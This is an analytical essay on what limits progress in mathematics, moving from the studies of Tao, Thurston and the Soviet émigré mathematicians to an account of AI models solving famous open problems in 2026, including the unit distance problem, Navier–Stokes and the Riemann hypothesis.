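Persistence matters, in Tao's experience, because many hard problems can be solved only by someone who patiently learns every existing technique, tries them in combination and isolates the one obstruction that needs a new idea. A mathematician used to quick success may lack the stamina for this and waste effort on original but unsuitable approaches. Tao says that outsiders overestimate how often a brilliant newcomer sees what methodical mathematicians missed.

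However, Tao conceded that a given mathematician would probably become more productive if their intelligence were raised to extraordinary levels and everything else, including work habits, stayed the same. This causal claim is the one that matters for human enhancement. *The cult of genius?* (2015), a post on the physicist Stephen Hsu's blog, adds that students at elite departments are already highly selected. The post's guess is that a typical one is well over three standard deviations above average in ability, a level that fewer than one person in a thousand reaches. A weak correlation within such a group is little evidence about how much ability matters in general.

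Tao's prediction also seems too strong. In the Olympiad study, scores predicted success even among people with doctorates, although the scores reflect more than intelligence.

### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

Tao ends his essay by saying that the aim of mathematics is to increase understanding, rather than to win prizes. William Thurston, whose geometrization conjecture Perelman proved, had already argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that we should not measure their progress by counting theorems.

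How progress is measured affects which constraint limits it. One person working alone can prove new theorems, but a theorem that only its discoverer can follow adds very little to human understanding, which also depends on whether other people have the time and background to learn it.

Thurston wrote that a mathematician can often explain the proof of an important theorem to another specialist in the same subfield in minutes. The same specialist would need an hour to learn it from a talk, and hours or days to learn it from the paper. Mathematicians in neighbouring subfields may not understand even the basic concepts, and much of the audience at an ordinary departmental lecture learns little.

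Thurston compared research to soccer, in which one or two players score all the goals but the whole team makes them possible. Mathematicians often advance as a group with shared ideas, and one member or another will almost inevitably prove the theorems along the way. A few are more likely than the rest to prove them, but they depend on what the group already understands. This resembles the imaginary field in which the ten ablest mathematicians only proved theorems sooner than others would have.

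Thurston had also noticed that when an average mathematician proves an important theorem, they often become much more productive. Their confidence rises, colleagues take their ideas more seriously, and the new way of thinking behind the theorem usually applies to other problems. If he is right, some of what looks like exceptional ability results from earlier success. Agarwal and Gaule found no such effect among teenagers who narrowly won an Olympiad medal, but a medal does not put a teenager at the centre of a research community.

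### Foliations and geometrization

Thurston's first research subject was foliations, which divide a space into layers like a stack of paper, except that the layers may curve and wind around one another. When he began as a graduate student, foliations were attracting attention from mathematicians in several branches of geometry. He soon proved a series of major theorems, including one that gives the exact condition for a space to have a foliation. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) records that he received the Oswald Veblen Prize in 1976 for this work.

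Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising others not to enter it, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and he soon turned to other subjects himself. He thought that interesting questions remained. His papers had assumed background that few readers shared, which made the main proofs hard to learn. He had also assumed that people wanted answers, but they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for their own theorems. By 1994, he thought, few mathematicians knew the theory as well as the experts had when he was a student. He believed that neighbouring areas would have advanced much faster if as many people had kept working on foliations.

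On Thurston's account, a sudden increase in peak ability reduced a field's later output. That would be strong evidence against the view that abler researchers automatically speed up a subject. But the account is his recollection of his own influence, and some people might have left the field anyway. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) uses the story to argue that mathematicians choose problems on which they expect a "contact of minds" with an audience. The story also supports the case for ability, since Thurston quickly proved results that many specialists working in the field had failed to prove.

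Thurston worked differently on his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional shapes. He proved his geometrization conjecture for a large class of them, called Haken manifolds, but the proof drew on ten areas of mathematics and almost nobody knew enough of them to follow it. At a 1980 workshop, he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts. Other parts were quick for analysts and slow for topologists, and some took an hour for everyone.

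This time, Thurston concentrated on teaching people the background. He sent his course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he was slow to publish all the proofs he knew, which left room for others to earn credit. Other mathematicians found their own proofs of his theorem, and the subject thrived. The second part of *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020) covers what followed, including proofs of conjectures that he had posed or that depended on his ideas.

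Thurston had a personal stake in this argument. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his geometrization work as an example of speculative mathematics, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. *Mathematical Illustration* says that the proof never appeared in full, but Thurston maintained that published sources by him and others documented it. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his essay but complained that it drew attention away from the reliability of the written record.

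Thurston worked on both subjects, which makes comparing them informative. The first shrank after he published theorems that few people could learn from, while the second grew after he spent years explaining his way of thinking. The comparison is not controlled, since the subjects differed and he was better known by the time he taught the second.

Geometrization does not fit Thurston's soccer metaphor well. He wrote that the conjecture was not in the path of any group, went against thirty years of trends in topology and surprised people. He attributed his unusual way of thinking partly to having taught himself a lot of mathematics. Other mathematicians' limited attention slowed the spread of his idea, but they probably would not have had it soon themselves. He also correctly predicted that the general proof would not come from extending his own argument.

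### The arrival of Soviet mathematicians

The collapse of the Soviet Union let economists measure what happens when many able mathematicians suddenly join an existing community. Soviet authorities had restricted contact with the West for decades, and the two sides had developed different strengths. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American paper in integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper in statistics.

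Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), identified 12,224 Soviet mathematicians active before the collapse. Of these, 1,051 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 had published an average of 17.8 papers between 1978 and 1991, compared with 8.1 for those who stayed and 6.7 for American mathematicians.

Some of the Soviet mathematicians also brought knowledge that Americans lacked. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for twenty years, although he had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a visiting Soviet mathematician, could help because Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems. After 1990, the share of American mathematicians' citations going to Soviet papers roughly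 tripled.

To estimate the effect on Americans' output, Borjas and Doran calculated how closely each person's earlier papers matched the distribution of Soviet work across 63 fields. They then fitted this equation:

y_i(t) = φ_i + φ_t + γX_i(t) + θ(T × Index_i) + ε_i(t)

Here y_i(t) is the number of papers that mathematician i published in year t. φ_i and φ_t allow for differences between people and between years, X_i(t) represents career experience, and ε_i(t) is the unexplained remainder. T is 0 before 1992 and 1 from then on, and Index_i measures overlap with Soviet research. θ is therefore the extra change in yearly output from 1992 on for someone with an overlap of 1, compared with someone with an overlap of 0.

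Using a correlation coefficient as the index, Borjas and Doran estimated θ at −0.133. Over the 17 years to 2008, a perfect correlation would therefore mean 2.2 fewer papers than no correlation, or about a third of the 6.8 that the average American published. They call this the average American's loss, but the average correlation among American thesis advisers was only 0.09, which would mean a loss of about 0.2 papers.

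The quarter of American mathematicians whose work was closest to Soviet mathematics published about 21% fewer papers between 1992 and 1999 than expected from their earlier careers. Early-career mathematicians had the most trouble staying in research. Among those with less than ten years' experience, a perfect correlation with Soviet work roughly tripled the rate at which people stopped publishing, compared with no correlation.

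Borjas and Doran also estimated the effect on the combined output of Americans active before the collapse and the émigrés who joined them. For the 1990s, they extrapolated from the Americans' earlier careers, and for the longer period, they used their equation to remove the estimated effect of overlap with Soviet work.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from Americans without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
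| Published by Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by émigrés in the US | 371 | 432 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |
| Total compared with expectation | −236 | +284 |
| Standard error of the difference | 190 | 167 |

Neither change in the total is statistically significant. In the 1990s, Americans published significantly fewer papers than expected, and the émigrés filled most of the gap. This fits the rival view well, because adding highly productive people changed who wrote the papers more than how many were written.

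The longer-term figures are less conclusive. Americans published about 149 fewer papers a year than expected, which is smaller than the standard error, so almost all of the émigrés' papers could have added to the total. Within two standard errors, the change in total output ranges from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 8%. Total citations were about 4% higher than expected, but this was not statistically significant either.

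Borjas and Doran think that a fixed number of jobs caused much of the displacement. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, full-time doctoral faculty in PhD-granting mathematics departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and the number at leading departments fell. Harvard's president and Jaffe, then its chair of mathematics, asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American departments, and all refused. Attention was also scarce, because leading mathematicians can absorb only so much new work, and an influx of good papers may leave other reasonably good ones unread.

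A comparison of the ten countries with the most mathematicians suggests that both jobs and attention mattered. Researchers with Soviet-like interests did worse where more émigrés arrived and where mathematicians published more in international journals, but ten countries are too few to separate the two effects with much confidence.

Able newcomers can also contribute through their students. Doctoral students of Soviet émigrés later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than students of American advisers whose work did not overlap with Soviet work, though this may be partly because good students sought out the émigrés. Students of Americans with Soviet-like interests did worse after 1992. Because these students and their advisers greatly outnumbered the émigrés and their students, Borjas and Doran estimate that the net effect on students was negative.

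### The burden of knowledge

Newcomers must learn a field's existing theory before they can add to it. Economists call the growing amount they have to learn the *burden of knowledge*. If a mathematician has a 40-year career and spends ten years learning the existing theory, thirty years remain for research. If the learning takes fifteen years, twenty-five remain, and the field loses a sixth of its research time without any change in ability. Researchers can adapt by starting research later, specialising more narrowly or working in larger teams. Patent records show that inventors have increasingly done all three.

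Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, looked for signs of this burden over 64 years among 48,851 researchers who had published in ten leading mathematics journals. They studied researchers' ages, team sizes and the number of references in papers. Trends in these measures are hard to interpret, because email and cheaper travel also make teamwork easier, and electronic searches make it easier to find papers to cite.

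*Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) uses the Soviet collapse to separate the burden of knowledge from these other trends. The collapse suddenly gave Western mathematicians a lot of unfamiliar research to learn. After 1990, teams grew more in subfields where Soviet mathematics had been strong than where it had been weak. Researchers in the Soviet-rich subfields also cited more earlier Soviet work and became more specialised, as the burden of knowledge would predict. However, some of the growth in teams may have come from collaboration with Soviet émigrés.

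Ability probably lightens the burden, since abler people may learn faster and master more fields. The median émigré to the United States had published in 5.5 fields, and the median American in two. The burden also shrinks when mathematicians find better concepts. Thurston's example is the word "manifold", which replaces a long description involving coordinates and determinants.

Knowledge can also disappear. In a 2010 MathOverflow answer, reprinted in the *Notices*, Thurston wrote that understanding decays as experts retire, die or move to other subjects. Later readers still have the symbols but may struggle to recover the ideas behind them, so some mathematicians have to spend time keeping old theory usable. The most able mathematicians also have limited time. While working on foliations, Thurston could prove theorems faster than he could write them up, and he later complained that the profession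 gave people like him more requests rather than more time.

### How long famous conjectures stay open

Another way to study the pace of mathematics is to measure how long well-known problems stay open. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when they were posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020.

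The average age of solved conjectures would be misleading, because it leaves out those still open, including some of the oldest. AI Impacts instead used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Let t_j be an age at which mathematicians resolved at least one conjecture, n_j the number known to have been open just before that age, and d_j the number resolved at it. The estimated share still open after t years is:

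S(t) = product of (1 − d_j/n_j) over all t_j ≤ t

For example, if fifty conjectures are still open when they reach age twenty and mathematicians solve one at that age, the estimated share still open falls by a fiftieth. An unsolved forty-year-old conjecture counts towards n_j until age forty and then leaves the calculation, because nobody knows when it will be solved.

The result closely matched an exponential curve, S(t) = e^(−λt), with a half-life of 117 years. Setting S(117) to one half gives λ = ln 2/117, or about 0.0059. An open conjecture therefore has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any given year and about a 6% chance in any given decade. The average wait is 1/λ, or about 169 years. In this model, a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last year.

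Bergal warns that the list is a biased sample. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and recent solutions are probably more memorable than earlier ones. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would make the half-life too long for ordinary problems. Waiting times vary widely even among well-known conjectures. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists the Adams conjecture, which took eight years to prove, and the Heawood conjecture, which took 78.

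Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, had also used Wikipedia's list. Of their 144 conjectures, 60 had been resolved and 84 were open. A constant resolution rate of about 1% a year fitted the data reasonably well, which gives an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of about 69. They concluded that the data were too sparse and historical conditions too changeable to establish the true distribution. In particular, the list seemed to be missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve.

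Hisano and Sornette nevertheless estimated a 41% chance that somebody would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. This problem, posed in 1971, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. At a constant rate of 1% a year, 41% is the chance of a solution at some point in the 53 years from 1971 to 2024. But they knew the problem was still open in 2012, and the same rate gives only an 11% chance for the remaining twelve years.

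### What a constant rate would mean

If the yearly chance of solving each conjecture really was constant while the number of mathematicians grew, the extra people might seem to have achieved very little. Hisano and Sornette use world population growth, about 1.8% a year in their model, as a probably low estimate of growth in the profession. At that rate, the number of mathematicians would increase about eightfold in 117 years, and the chance per mathematician would fall to about an eighth.

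This need not mean that mathematicians became less productive. The number of conjectures in Hisano and Sornette's data also grew by about 2% a year, so the number of mathematicians per conjecture may have hardly changed. Mathematicians together could then solve more conjectures each year even though each conjecture was no more likely to be solved. But if the profession grew much faster than world population, the growth in conjectures would explain only part of the apparent decline in output per mathematician.

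The remaining problems may also be harder on average. Suppose half of all conjectures start with a 2% yearly chance of being solved and the other half with a 0.2% chance, for an average of 1.1%. After a century with no change in effort, most of the easier ones are gone, and the average chance for the rest is about 0.5%. Effort per problem would have to more than double to keep the rate constant. The rate could therefore stay flat even if there were many more mathematicians or their methods were much better.

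It could also be an artefact of which conjectures people remember. If conjectures solved within five years rarely become famous, improvements that help mathematicians solve new problems quickly will barely show up in the data. The half-life is a reasonable starting point for guessing how long a famous problem will stay open, but it is poor evidence about what limits mathematics.

### What defenders of the ability view can reply

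Someone who thinks ability is the binding constraint can object that paper counts inevitably miss much of the émigrés' contribution. If departments have a fixed number of research posts and journals have limited space, total output cannot rise much, however good the newcomers are. The objection is sound, but anyone who makes it accepts part of the rival view, namely that posts and readers were the binding constraint on ordinary output in the 1990s.

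A stronger reply is that average effects are weak evidence about the very best work. Borjas and Doran found that after 1992, the most exposed quarter of American mathematicians published about 18% fewer papers in the top tenth by citations and about 15% fewer in the top twentieth. For the top hundredth, the estimated fall was 11%, but this could easily have been chance. Even the top hundredth includes many papers that don't compare to solving a famous problem. Perelman's proof consisted of three papers, so another mathematician like him would barely change a count of papers. The émigrés also brought new theory and competition as well as ability, so even a precise estimate of migration's total effect would not isolate the effect of ability.

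The ability view can also account for a constant rate of solving famous conjectures. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 randomly chosen people will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Having ten times as many people therefore raises the highest ability only modestly. If mathematics already attracts most of the most able people, recruiting more from lower down the curve doesn't raise it at all. A profession could therefore grow many times larger and still have few people able to solve its hardest problems. But the rate could also be constant because mathematicians, however able, had to wait for each piece of theory before starting on the next.

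## What cheap machine reasoning did to open problems in 2026

In 2026, AI models became able to work on research problems for a few hundred dollars per problem, and companies, students and hobbyists tried them on thousands of open questions. This was close to a sudden, large increase in the thinking available to mathematics, the effects of which cannot be seen in studies of migration or Olympiad contestants. Mathematicians started the year with the theory they already had and still ran no experiments, so the year is a reasonable test of whether the amount of thinking available was what limited progress. If it was, the number of solved problems should have jumped.

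Progress on open problems did jump in 2026, but it is less clear which kind of thinking had been scarce, because a language model supplies several kinds at once. Companies can run thousands of copies of a model, none of which has to spend time teaching. Its training data cover every branch of mathematics, and the best models of late 2026 may be able to solve problems that no living person can.

### Erdős problems

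The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, ranging from curiosities to major problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved. By August 2025 he had listed nearly 1,000. Over the previous twenty months, 111 had changed from "open" to "solved", some because someone had found or confirmed an old proof.

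In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, a college dropout, started giving batches of these problems to OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.2. The model made little headway if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Their first apparent success, on Christmas morning, was a problem that Erdős had resolved in 1977. By 4 January they had a solution to Problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Price would ask a chatbot for a proof, give it to a fresh copy of the chatbot to criticise, and repeat this until the argument looked sound. He says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the results himself.

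Companies soon tried the same list more systematically. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that Bloom had marked as open. It had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team announced that its best system had solved 9 of 353 problems (2.5%) on its own, "at the per-problem cost of a few hundred dollars". If every problem attempted cost $300, including the unsolved ones, each solution cost about $12,000.

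Bloom was surprised that, until mid-May, most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates with public models rather than from the companies.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Each point in a large grid has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², so shrinking the grid fivefold raises the count to about 6n. With the best choice of scale, the number of pairs is n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

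On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the new arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The best upper bound, from 1984, is still about n^(4/3), so the true growth rate is unknown.

The idea came from algebraic number theory, which studies factorisation in number systems larger than the whole numbers. A grid point (a, b) corresponds to the Gaussian integer a + bi, where i² = −1. In the Gaussian integers, 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Multiplying 2 + i by itself gives 3 + 4i, which, like 5, lies at distance 5 from zero. Different combinations of the same factors thus give the same distance in different directions. The new construction replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated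 number systems, whose richer symmetries give many more differences of length one. The proof that suitable systems exist uses infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory. Algebraic number theorists knew both well but were surprised that either had consequences for points in a plane.

Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a streamlined version, and nobody has since found the argument to be wrong. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reprints remarks by Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the argument the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, not only as a sign of what might come.

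On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture is, roughly, that a polynomial map reversible near every point is reversible as a whole. On 1 August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The tokens (units of text) needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without finding a solution.

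### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether the equations can break down. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its model had found a case where the equations break down. Ten thousand copies of the model worked together for 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* mentions reports that the computing cost millions of dollars.

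Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted his own progress with Alpöge. They had followed a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports, and had used several language models. Buckmaster had kept drafts in OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, and Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as saying that he did not know whether the company had used them. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work early. The dispute matters because two solutions on one day would be good evidence only if they were independent that the problem had become ripe for solution.

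OpenAI's result covers a version of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The result came with a machine-checked proof, but a Cambridge team later found that this proof differs from the argument in the accompanying paper. Understanding AI reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November.

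### The release of 6 October

In late September, OpenAI claimed that a model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in under a month of training. On 6 October it published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* with 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and a typical result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt.

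Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions in special cases for another 27%. About 42% had machine-checked proofs. The three reviewers judged at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal. The paper on the Riemann zeta function, which had needed more than the standard three hours, was probably one of them.

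The zeta function extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex values of s. Its zeros, the values of s where it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. All the zeros that matter have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that the real part is always 1/2. The October paper proved that it is never above 7/8 and, by symmetry, never below 1/8. Earlier work had excluded only a thin region at each edge of the range from 0 to 1, and that region narrowed as the imaginary part grew. The new bound implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is wrong by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that is about 10^14, compared with about 10^8 under the full hypothesis, leaving out smaller factors in both cases.

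Another paper claimed to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every equation with whole-number coefficients, such as y² = x³ − 2, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The new proof depends on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

Corrections began at once. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

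### How large the October jump was

The October release is the most useful evidence of the year because OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems the model had tried. The earlier tests are hard to compare with it because they used different problems and methods.

| Test | Problems tried | New solutions claimed | Share | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind-led team, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% | not reported |
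| DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | a few hundred dollars per problem |
| OpenAI, August | undisclosed | 10 | unknown | about $2,000 for all ten |
| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 | 372, of which about 234 in full | 9.3%, or 5.9% in full | roughly $100 to $1,000 per result |

The last cost is a very rough estimate by Leech and his co-authors and covers only the successes. If every failure used as much computing as a success, the whole exercise cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. Even $17,000 is well below a year's pay for a research mathematician.

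OpenAI's release looks like about a decade of progress in one day. Bergal's Wikipedia data implied that about 0.6% of open problems are solved each year. At that rate, in a collection of 4,000 open problems, it would take about ten years to solve the 234 that OpenAI claims to have solved in full, and more than sixteen to solve all 372.

The comparison is unfair because the two sets of problems differ. Wikipedia's conjectures are famous, often for being hard, while most of the 4,000 problems OpenAI chose are presumably more obscure. Obscure problems may be solved faster even without AI. Bloom's list gives a rough idea of how much faster. If 111 out of at most 1,000 Erdős problems changed status in twenty months, the yearly rate was around 7%, and the October release would amount to less than a year of progress at that rate. The rate is unreliable, though. Counting rediscovered proofs as solutions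 makes it too high, and treating the whole list as open from the start makes it too low.

The ten-year figure may be too small. Leech and his co-authors report apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 open problems placed highest in an AI-compiled ranking. That is 18%, twice the rate for the release as a whole, and solving that share at 0.6% a year would take over thirty years. The ranking is only the opinion of AI models, but the higher success rate is a reason to doubt that the model succeeded only on trivial questions.

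The rates also measure different things. Bergal counted accepted solutions after a year of whatever work mathematicians happened to do, which for many conjectures was probably none. OpenAI counted its own claimed solutions after a few hours of deliberate work on each problem. OpenAI could not expect to solve another 6% by repeating the exercise the next day, because the model had already solved the problems it found easiest. The success rate also depends heavily on the choice of problems. Leech and his co-authors note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%.

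The size of the jump is therefore uncertain by a factor of thirty or more, but there is little doubt that it happened. A few hours of computing per problem produced hundreds of claimed results across most areas of mathematics, and no group of people had ever released anything comparable at once.

### The claims of 26 October

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes three more results that OpenAI announced on 26 October. One was a claimed proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture concerns how small a region can be if a thin needle can point in every direction inside it, and mathematicians had already proved it in up to three dimensions. Another was a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how quickly any algorithm can solve a certain standard problem in logic. Computer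 scientists have used this assumption to argue that many other tasks must be slow. OpenAI published the model's output on both problems so that experts could study it.

OpenAI's third claim was that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, has a sound mathematical foundation. This is part of another Millennium problem, which also requires a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", a minimum energy for its particles. OpenAI did not publish the 1,147-page proof but gave it to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. Because outsiders cannot read the proof, the claim is of little use as evidence about what limits mathematics. At the end of October, the other two claims were too recent for experts to have worked out what they meant.

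### The Riemann hypothesis

In August someone at Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as saying it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no conventional paper, because the machine-written draft was more than 250,000 pages long. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. The proof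 also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for all the functions to which mathematicians would like to extend it, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Institute's rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance before it considers a prize. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) reports that by early December the institute had not decided how to treat a proof found with AI.

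The method descends from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about polynomials. To show that a certain set of points could not be too large, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that was zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every point in the set, the set has at most ten points. One checks for repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody could simply copy the argument for the original hypothesis.

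*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge says he started from two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and found the corresponding situation for the real problem, where a chain of transformations called theta lifts could replace repeated zeros. Claude worked out that, for a sum over numbers up to X, the chain needed about √X links, or 1,000 for numbers up to a million. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. He dates the work from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result connected with Stepanov's method, to 16 November, when he and Claude had the generalised version. His is the only account available, and he admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude contributed.

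Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked on the draft of about 940 pages for almost twelve years without AI. Brian Conrad, his former thesis adviser, called it credible, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, but Masullo said it was not fit to submit. Vakil later reported that several people had used AI to find possible problems in it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. If Masullo can repair them, one person working for long enough could also have solved the Riemann Hypothesis. Until then, his draft shows only that at least one person had a serious approach.

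Few people expected a solution in 2026. Terence Tao's guess, made 35 days before the announcement, was around 2050, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus were predicting 2035.

### Neglected problems

The simplest explanation of the jump is that many problems were open because hardly anyone competent had spent time on them. On this reading, AI mainly supplied hours of attention, not talent. The early Erdős results fit this well. Of the thirteen problems that the DeepMind-led team dealt with in January, nine already had published solutions that mathematicians had not had time to find. Price and Barreto used a model available to any paying customer to make progress on questions that most professionals had never considered.

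Bloom's website also provides a small test without AI. In August 2025 he added a comments section, and within months people were solving problems together. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and almost finished a master's degree in mathematics, shared progress he had made on Problem 1102 without AI. Tao questioned the argument, and van Doorn convinced him that it was right. The website had directed both men's attention to the same neglected question without making either a better mathematician.

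But neglect cannot explain the unit distance result. Noga Alon of Princeton wrote, in a comment OpenAI published with the proof, that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suggests in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that people made little progress because they believed the conjecture, and so presumably did not look hard for a counterexample. A model can try to disprove a statement as easily as it can try to prove it, and has no career to risk on an unpopular guess. This probably explains only a minority of the later results, since only 78 of the 372 in the October release (21%) were counterexamples.

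### Knowledge of several fields

Breadth of knowledge better explains the unit distance result. The result applied tools from one subfield to a problem in another, and few people knew both well enough to see the connection. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

The follow-up work supports this reading. Sawin found an explicit value for δ almost immediately. Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, which says that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. Other researchers applied similar ideas to problems in geometry and computing. Human mathematicians extended the proof within weeks, so they evidently had the ability to use the connection once they knew about it.

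The October paper on the zeta function may be a similar case. According to Leech and his co-authors, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. But that description was written in hindsight, and most ideas in mathematics look like combinations of older ones once somebody has written them down. Perelman's proof also joined two subjects that had seemed unrelated. When people talk about mathematical ability, they arguably mean seeing which of thousands of possible combinations will work.

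The shortage of breadth is closely related to the burden of knowledge, since nobody has time to reach the frontier of twenty fields. If a lack of breadth was what limited progress, more able researchers would help to the extent that they learn faster, but better textbooks, wider collaboration and AI models that can search the literature would help too.

### Problems that had defeated the best people

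The Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence that peak ability was scarce. The best number theorists had worked on it for over 160 years, so it was not neglected. People also didn't think that another field already had the right tools. Tao had said in a March interview, quoted in Understanding AI, that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

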